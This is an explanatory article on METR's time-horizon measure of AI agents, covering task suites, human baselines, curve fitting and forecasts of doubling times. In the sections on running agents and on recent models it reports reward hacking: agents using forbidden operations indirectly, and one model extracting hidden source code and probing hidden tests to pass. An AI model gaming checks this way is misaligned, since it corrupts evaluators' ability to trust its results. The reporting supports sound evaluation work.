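# Extrapolating AI task-completion time horizons to forecast the automation of software work

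## What is a time horizon, and why use it to forecast?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The research nonprofit METR introduced the measure in March 2025, mainly for software work. Forecasters have since used it to estimate when AI will be able to complete engineering projects that take a person weeks or months.

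An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given *success rate*. The length is the task's *human time*, which is how long it takes a competent programmer who has never seen the code. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with tools and a program that lets it act over many steps, so it can read files, run code, look at errors and try again. If an agent completes about half of the tasks that take such a programmer two hours, such as finding and fixing a bug, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon, which is more useful to someone who needs dependable work, is shorter. If the best agent a year later completes half of all four-hour tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled in a year, so the *doubling time* is one year.

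"Half the time" could mean that an agent succeeds in half its attempts at any given task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, reports results between these two extremes. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every attempt at around a third, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore describes an agent's record over a collection of tasks and is a poor guide to any single one. For many failures, a second attempt would probably not have helped.

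The tasks themselves vary a great deal. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, give examples at several lengths:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
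| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies up to 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

Around one hour, by their reckoning, a task first becomes substantial enough to stand alone as a piece of paid work.

### Why count in human time

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which each model gets a percentage score. A benchmark saturates when models score near 100%. It can then no longer distinguish between them, so researchers move to a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Kwa and colleagues point out that this prevents any meaningful comparison between models such as GPT-2 from 2019 and Claude 3.7 from 2025. Benchmark builders also tend to select problems that current models get wrong, which makes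 models look worse relative to humans than they would on an ordinary sample of work.

A manager can't tell from a model's 70% score on a programming test whether it could move a company's records to a new database. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement accompanying the paper, the models of early 2025 outperformed experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled remote assistant work. Sorting tasks by how long they take a person explained much of this gap. The models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a person under four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. METR's interpretation was that agents often had the skills for each step but failed when they had to string many steps together.

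Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second question and a month-long project on the same scale. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks, and takes METR's clear trend as a sign that the measure captures something real. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

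Measuring tasks by their length also doesn't stop a particular set of them from running out. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) wrote that even its enlarged task suite was nearly saturated and that it needed longer tasks to keep measuring. But longer tasks extend the existing scale, whereas a new percentage benchmark starts another one. This continuity is the main attraction of time horizons for forecasters who want a single trend line over many years.

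### Where the idea came from

"Horizon" entered AI forecasting with a different meaning. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate when anyone could afford the computing power to train a transformative AI, one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training was a product:

*training computation = F × H × KP^α*

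*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, while *K* and *α* are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the model's size. *H* is the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Someone can tell almost at once if the model is learning to predict the next word, but it might take years of experience if the model is learning to run a company.

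Because *H* multiplies everything else, training on a problem with a horizon of one subjective hour takes 3,600 times as much computation as training on an otherwise identical problem with a horizon of one second. Cotra thought horizons from a second to several years were plausible, and named this as her biggest source of uncertainty. According to a summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI, the central estimate ranges from about 10^32 operations for short horizons to about 10^37 for long ones.

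Cotra's horizon describes a training problem, while METR's describes a finished agent. She connects the two kinds of horizon once in her report, where she says that the tasks GPT-3 could do would mostly take a person less than a minute and treats this as consistent with a short training horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the report the first discussion of horizons that it knows of.

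Richard Ngo (2023) applied the idea to performance instead of training. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposed a sliding scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than a single threshold. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them. A one-second AGI would have to outperform those experts at recognising objects or judging grammar, a one-hour AGI at exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at writing large software applications or founding a startup. Ngo rated the systems of 2023 as one-second AGIs, close to one minute and a couple of years short of one hour.

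Ngo expected length to matter mainly because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people. A language model also drifts further from anything in its training data the longer it works, and training on long tasks takes more computation, as Cotra's formula implies. When asked in the comments for a date, Ngo guessed that *t* would increase tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. He called the figure a very rough ballpark that he could be persuaded to double or halve. One commenter expected growth to start slower and then accelerate.

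Another commenter objected that two month-long tasks can have little in common. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and AI might soon do it. Spending a month designing a new kind of laser sensor requires building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet, which the commenter thought language models would never manage without new algorithms. Ngo conceded that AI would not learn to do all one-month tasks at the same time, and claimed only that it would learn them closer together than one would otherwise expect. Any forecast that uses task length depends on this weaker, empirical claim.

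*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human task times from model performance, credits METR with making Ngo's idea measurable. According to its self-description in the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*, the organization began inside the Alignment Research Center and now works independently on whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks to society. That purpose explains its interest in programming tasks, since an AI that can do long technical work unaided could also do dangerous things unaided.

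Ngo's t-AGI must beat most experts across most cognitive work. To measure a time horizon, METR tested a much narrower range of work. It paid professionals to attempt a fixed set of software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and estimated each agent's horizon from a curve fitted to its successes and failures.

### The forecast

According to the forecast, the time horizon of the best agents doubles at a steady rate, so we can calculate when they will be able to complete software projects that take a person a month.

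A month here means about 167 working hours. Starting from a two-hour horizon, an agent has to improve about 83-fold, which is a little more than six doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the long-run rate in METR's original paper, that takes just under four years. METR noted in its announcement that a tenfold error in the measured horizon moves the arrival date by only about two years. The forecast is much more sensitive to a change in the doubling time. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a note on the measure's limitations, published by METR (2026), that the important results were the slope of the trend and the date for month-long tasks, not the exact horizon of any particular model.

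Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the target because Ngo had listed what a one-month AGI could do, and because new employees often take about a month to become worth their pay. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn to do useful work at a company as a new hire does. They add that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not one-month AGI. It is also not fully clear what such a horizon would mean in practice, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long human work involves other people. According to the limitations note, the tasks cannot settle how much feedback from a manager an agent with a very long horizon would still need.

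### Three misreadings

A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they have less to look up. Similarly, an agent running all night is not evidence of an overnight horizon. According to the AI Futures Project, extra time does not help an AI with a task beyond its horizon. People's scores keep rising as they work, while the AI's level off.

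METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. By this definition, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text is also many short tasks, because a thousand people could divide up either job without talking to one another. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The forecast for month-long projects concerns work of that kind, so a company's month of small, unrelated fixes would not qualify.

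An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job. When horizons stood at about an hour, Epoch AI pointed out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them. METR notes that its human times come from people who are new to the problem, so eight hours on its scale is closer to a day's work by a freelancer or a new hire than by someone who has known the code for years, and who might finish the same job much sooner. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and aims that no program can check.

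Even a programmer whose work resembles METR's tasks could not hand an agent every task shorter than the horizon. At a 50% success rate, someone has to find out which half failed, and according to the limitations note, some tasks are worth automating only when the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

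## How is a model's time horizon measured?

### The tasks

METR built its first task suite, TH1, from 170 tasks in three collections. The shortest come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the person or model sees four file names, including *credentials.txt* and *main.py*, and picks the file most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA to measure models from before 2023, because GPT-3 failed every longer task. They wrote the questions without trying them on any model, to avoid favouring what models find easy, and then dropped five that more than one person got wrong.

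Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take between one minute and 30 hours. Each has written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. The nine-minute bug in a molecular simulation, mentioned earlier, is an HCAST task. The designers wanted realistic work that someone with a few years' experience could do, rather than the hardest problems they could find. Almost all the tasks can be done by typing commands and editing text, because the models of the time were weaker with images.

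The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. In one, the agent has to make a script that trains a language model on extra data run as fast as possible without changing what the script does. These tasks have no natural end point, so METR gives all seven a human time of eight hours and checks whether the agent's score matches what people achieved in about that time.

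Each task in the suite has been completed by at least one person, so none is impossible. SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so horizons between those lengths are hard to measure. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private to stop models from training on them.

### Timing the people

METR calls the people it times *baseliners*. Most are contractors who work professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

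For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. About half of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR employees answered the SWAA questions in a custom web app, because the usual setup adds several seconds to every measurement, which is too much for a two-second task. People attempting RE-Bench tasks had eight hours to score as highly as they could. An agent succeeds at one of these tasks if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have made this threshold slightly too high.

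The human time of an HCAST task is the *geometric mean* of the completion times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, and for three it is the cube root. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. A few people tend to take several times longer than the rest, and the geometric mean gives those slow attempts less influence. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted the performance of AI models better than the ordinary average did.

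The measurement excludes people's failed attempts for two reasons. First, working out how people's chances of success rise with time on each task would take many more attempts. Second, people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, because a baseliner who was stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to a more promising task.

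Counting only successes makes the recorded times too short, because the people who succeed at a hard task tend to be those who found it relatively quick. An agent that completes the task then gets too little credit. Kwa and colleagues think this matters most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. The bias would lead METR to underestimate both the horizons of recent models and the pace of improvement.

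Kwa and colleagues also estimated a time horizon for the human baseliners, as if they were an AI model. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the failures that the pay scheme encouraged. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that a model is better than a professional programmer.

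METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so it estimated how long they would take a human. It drew on similar tasks that people had completed and on staff trial runs that did not follow the full baselining rules.

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave baseliners several real issues from METR's own code that its maintainers had also fixed. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a baseliner 81 minutes. Across the issues with both measurements, the baseliners were roughly five to 18 times slower. The agents' results fitted the baseliners' times much better than the maintainers'. This supports METR's choice to time skilled outsiders, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only a handful of issues.

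The human times for the shortest HCAST tasks may reflect overhead as much as difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Running the agents

A *scaffold* is the program that lets a language model act as an agent. In the simplest version, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Another scaffold, Triframe, prompts the model for a plan and six possible next actions. The model then rates each action twice, and the scaffold carries out the one with the best average rating.

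The choice of scaffold can affect the result, so METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. Staff use these to pick a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures, such as incorrectly formatted commands. The practice tasks are separate from the ones used to measure the time horizon, which makes METR less likely to tune the scaffold to the test.

An agent's results on the same task can vary, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. By mid-2026, METR was using six runs. Each run has a time limit and a limit on *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Staff check afterwards whether the token limit was high enough, because an agent that runs out of tokens may fail a task it could otherwise complete.

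The scoring program then marks each run. Many tasks are scored only as right or wrong. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a threshold for success, which for HCAST is the same target the baseliners had to reach. The later analysis uses only successes and failures, so an agent that narrowly misses the target gets no more credit than one that made no progress.

An agent can also pass the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One RE-Bench task asks for a text-prediction model built without certain standard operations. Kwa and colleagues found that agents sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that no automatic check could detect, though this had little effect on their results. METR now searches the records of each run for suspicious behaviour, using keywords, language models and its own staff. Several people review the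 suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. According to METR, the runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because of this review and technical breakdowns.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for every task and a list of successes and failures for every agent. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped *logistic curve* as tasks get longer:

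*success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the probability of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the task's length, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to 20, multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, exp(−*b*).

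For each agent separately, METR finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's actual results most probable. The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, so it only has to estimate *h* and *b* for the agent. An agent's horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other agents performed, and it is measured in hours instead of on an abstract scale.

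The fit does not use the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth in horizons is therefore an empirical finding, not a result of the statistical model's assumptions.

The curve is a simplification. Kwa and colleagues describe the fit as fairly good, but the curve falls smoothly, while actual success rates drop abruptly between the SWAA questions and the HCAST tasks. The formula also does not account for lucky guesses, although someone choosing at random would get a quarter of the four-option SWAA questions right. This omission matters only for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

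Before fitting, METR reduces the weight of tasks that are similar to each other. Many tasks belong to *families* of close variants, such as making a three-by-three crossword and making a five-by-five one. An agent that can do one variant can often do the others, so ten variants provide much less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, which means a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

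### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts tasks of four lengths, and each length carries the same total weight. The success rates below are invented. The last column shows the best-fitting curve's predictions.

| Human time | Agent's success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 15% | 15% |

The fit gives *h* ≈ 2.54 hours and *b* ≈ 0.65. As a check on the one-hour row, log₂ 2.54 − log₂ 1 is about 1.35. Multiplying this by 0.65 gives about 0.87, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.87)) is about 71%.

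The 50% horizon is *h*, the point at which the curve crosses 50%, or about 2 hours 32 minutes. No task in the example takes that long. The horizon depends on the results from all four lengths.

The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the formula gives 0.8. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.65 gives 2.13, so the 80% horizon is 2.13 halvings below the 50% horizon. That is about 4.4 times shorter, or 35 minutes. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. For the real models in their paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

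### How uncertain is the answer?

A different set of tasks would have produced a somewhat different horizon. METR estimates this variation with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the real task suite. Each time, METR draws task families at random, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. It then fits the curve again and records the new horizon. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval.

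These intervals can be very wide. On TH1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to just over 21 hours. The intervals are wide partly because tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for an AI. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AIs, it would overestimate every model's horizon. Because all the models share this error, it affects comparisons between them less than it affects any single estimate.

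The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact, even where they come from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in these times and found that the intervals widened by 14%.

### TH1.1: more long tasks

By late 2025, the best agents could do most of the tasks in TH1, and few of the rest were long enough to test these agents properly. In January 2026, METR released an enlarged suite, TH1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, for a total of 228. METR also revised the definition or human time of 53 others, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily cheat.

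The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With more long tasks, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12, while its estimated horizon rose slightly to 5 hours 20 minutes. But METR had properly timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's figure for human time, while a typical task has had about four human attempts.

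At the same time, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the move affected the results, it compared five models on the old tasks using both systems. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. Most of these differences could be noise, but o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them.

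Changing the tasks affected horizons more than changing the software did. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The two suites therefore measure slightly different things, even though the results of both are given in hours.

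### TH2: tasks longer than a month of work

TH1.1 soon became too easy as well. If a stronger agent attempted the tasks in the worked example, it might succeed at 98%, 95%, 85% and 65% of them, from shortest to longest. Because it would complete more than half of even the 16-hour tasks, the curve would cross 50% beyond the longest task, at about 34 hours. If it completed 75% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the estimate would be about 78 hours. The estimate is this sensitive because there are no tasks above 16 hours to test where the agent's success rate falls below 50%. In May 2026, when METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

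METR introduced a new suite, TH2, that November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside other tests of how well public models can do AI research. The longest tasks would take a person about 200 hours, somewhat more than a work-month. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

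METR formally baselined few of the TH2 tasks and estimated the human time for most of them. Timing people on work this long is very expensive. A 200-hour task would occupy one baseliner for five working weeks. Four attempts, the typical number for a task in TH1.1, would take 800 hours, or nearly a third of all the human time that went into TH1. Some of those attempts would probably fail.

With TH2, METR no longer has to extend the curve far beyond its longest task to measure a horizon of several days, but the result depends more heavily on how accurately people estimate the length of tasks nobody has timed. If the estimates for the long tasks were all twice the true length, a horizon in that range would also be about double its true value, and an agent would appear to reach month-long tasks roughly one doubling time too early.

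## How fast has the time horizon grown?

Between February 2019 and November 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks rose from about two seconds to about a working week. That is roughly 16 doublings, or one every six months on average. But growth was uneven, and forecasters disagree about how much of the past data to use when they extrapolate.

### The measurements

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Suite |
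|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | TH1.1 |
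| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | over 16 hours, beyond the reliable range | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | TH2 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the horizons of recent models too long. The correction shortened them by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 12-hour figure and the five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The entries from GPT-4 to GPT-5 date from before the correction, so GPT-5's horizon in particular may be slightly too long.

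The most recent entries are the least certain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand; *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes it from The Information's reporting on METR's November update.

METR also doesn't measure every leading model. In May 2026 it had no horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 that June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal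 the hidden tests. If METR counts such runs as failures, the horizon is shorter, and a trend line that includes the model rises less steeply.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR fits its trend line to the models that set a new record. Claude Opus 4, for example, came out a month after o3 but had a horizon of only 1 hour 41 minutes on TH1.1, so it doesn't count. METR then regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the release date, which means finding the straight line that passes as close as possible to the points:

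*log₂ h = a + s × release date*

Here *h* is the horizon and *a* sets the height of the line. The slope *s* is the number of doublings per month, because the horizon doubles each time its base-2 logarithm rises by one. The doubling time is therefore 1/*s* months.

For example, the five models in the table from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 came out 0, 2, 6, 9 and 12 months after February 2025. Their horizons are 60, 121, 214, 300 and 720 minutes, which have base-2 logarithms of about 5.9, 6.9, 7.7, 8.2 and 9.5. The best-fitting line through these logarithms rises by 0.27 a month, so the horizon doubles every 1/0.27, or 3.7, months. At that rate, it grows more than ninefold in a year.

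A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR also fitted a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, a form of superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would level off at some maximum, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, small differences between measurements would produce very different estimates of that maximum. The comparison predates every model in the table after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence on whether growth has since become faster than exponential.

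### The published estimates

| Models in the fit | Suite | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | TH1 | about 7 | – | 3.3× |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 6.4 | 5.3–7.3 | 3.6× |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 before 2023, then TH1.1 | 6.5 | – | 3.6× |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 5.4 | 4.2–6.9 | 4.6× |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 4.3 | 3.5–5.3 | 6.9× |
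| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 3.6 | – | 10× |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 2.9 | – | 17× |
| Published November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | 3.6 | 2.1–4.9 | 10× |

METR noticed early that the recent data points rose faster than the rest, and its original paper raised the possibility that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the TH1.1 release, an early estimate of three to five months was based on only six models. In its March 2025 announcement, METR was confident only that the horizon doubled one to four times a year, or every three to 12 months. Nearly every later estimate falls within that range.

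For models since 2023, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new suite, TH1.1, than on TH1, because the horizons of the GPT-4 models fell while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. The TH1.1 estimate lies within the interval for TH1, but this is limited reassurance because the two suites share most of their tasks, and the interval, as METR points out, reflects how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set. METR also remeasured only 14 of the 33 earlier models. The others were no longer available, needed a different scaffold, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

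In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Those bounds correspond to about fiftyfold and fivefold growth per year. The interval excludes the original estimate of seven months but includes the 4.3 months that METR had measured for models since 2023. The new result therefore confirms the faster pace but does not show further acceleration.

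### How far back should the line go?

On TH1.1, a trend line starting in 2019 gives a doubling time more than twice as long as one starting in 2024. The starting date affects the doubling time much more than errors in the human task times do. When ErnestScribbler tried different ways of treating those times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

An estimate from a short window responds quickly to a change of pace, but a single model can alter it substantially. On TH1, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes that November. The doubling time between those two models is about eight months, which would suggest that growth had returned to the old trend. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes. The doubling time from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 is four and a half months.

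A measurement error at one end also matters less over a long window. Suppose METR's estimates of human time on TH2 make GPT-6 Astra's horizon look twice as long as it is. If we count a working week as 40 hours and date the model to November 2026, the doubling time from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra would appear to be four months when it is really six. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the same error would make it appear to be 4.7 months instead of 5.2.

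A long window has the drawback of averaging over different ways of training models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned only to predict text. More recently, developers have also relied heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The early measurements also come from different tasks, since the oldest models could do little beyond the single-step SWAA questions. To check whether this difference in tasks distorted the trend, Kwa and colleagues left out SWAA, fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 and extended it backwards. The line agreed with the trend since 2019, but they did this check before most of the fast growth.

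#### The case for a break in 2024

On TH1.1, the horizon grew only from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to five minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024. It then grew twelvefold in nine months, to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and twelvefold again in the following year, to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6.

Other benchmarks show a similar change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on a single capability scale. Its search for a date when progress changed speed picked out April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This narrowly missed the threshold of two that the researchers had set for detecting an acceleration. The evidence is still useful because it doesn't rely on METR's human times, which could distort the horizon trend.

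Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the faster growth. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. On this view, the fast pace is real but temporary, and forecasters shouldn't extrapolate it for many years.

#### The case for one noisy line

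Time horizons have always grown unevenly. On TH1, the doubling time was about seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, 11 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and under four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2023, someone who looked only at the jump to GPT-4 could have concluded that the trend had changed, but horizons barely grew over the following year.

A trend line fitted to data from 2024 onward is steeper because it starts near the end of this standstill. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-2's two seconds, it would have reached 17 minutes by May 2024, but GPT-4o's horizon was only five minutes. By February 2025 the same trend would have reached 42 minutes, not far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour. Much of the rapid growth between those dates could therefore have been a return to the old trend.

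Yearly figures calculated at the time were also less dramatic. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, compared with 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on TH1. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

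Part of the speed-up may also come from how difficulty varies with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. GPT-4o's time horizon was inside this range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it nine months later. A modest improvement in ability could have produced most of that increase. Nguyen and Fithian don't apply their result to 2024, and it can't explain the growth from one hour to 12, where difficulty again rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

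#### What the later models add

A single trend line that doubles every seven months is now hard to defend, though it was reasonable in early 2025. Extended from GPT-2 to November 2026, the line reaches about five and a half hours, while METR's newest result is about seven times as long. Even if the TH2 estimates are double what they should be, that result is still more than three times the line's value.

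The speed-up also appears without TH2. At a doubling time of seven months, going from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 would have taken almost nine months, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed after two and a half. This jump is weak evidence by itself because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide. But the jump and the results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra together fit a doubling time of around four months better than one of seven.

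It is less clear whether the pace changed abruptly or has been increasing gradually. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster who treats 2024 as a one-off break will expect the doubling time to stay at its new level, while one who sees a gradual acceleration will expect it to keep falling.

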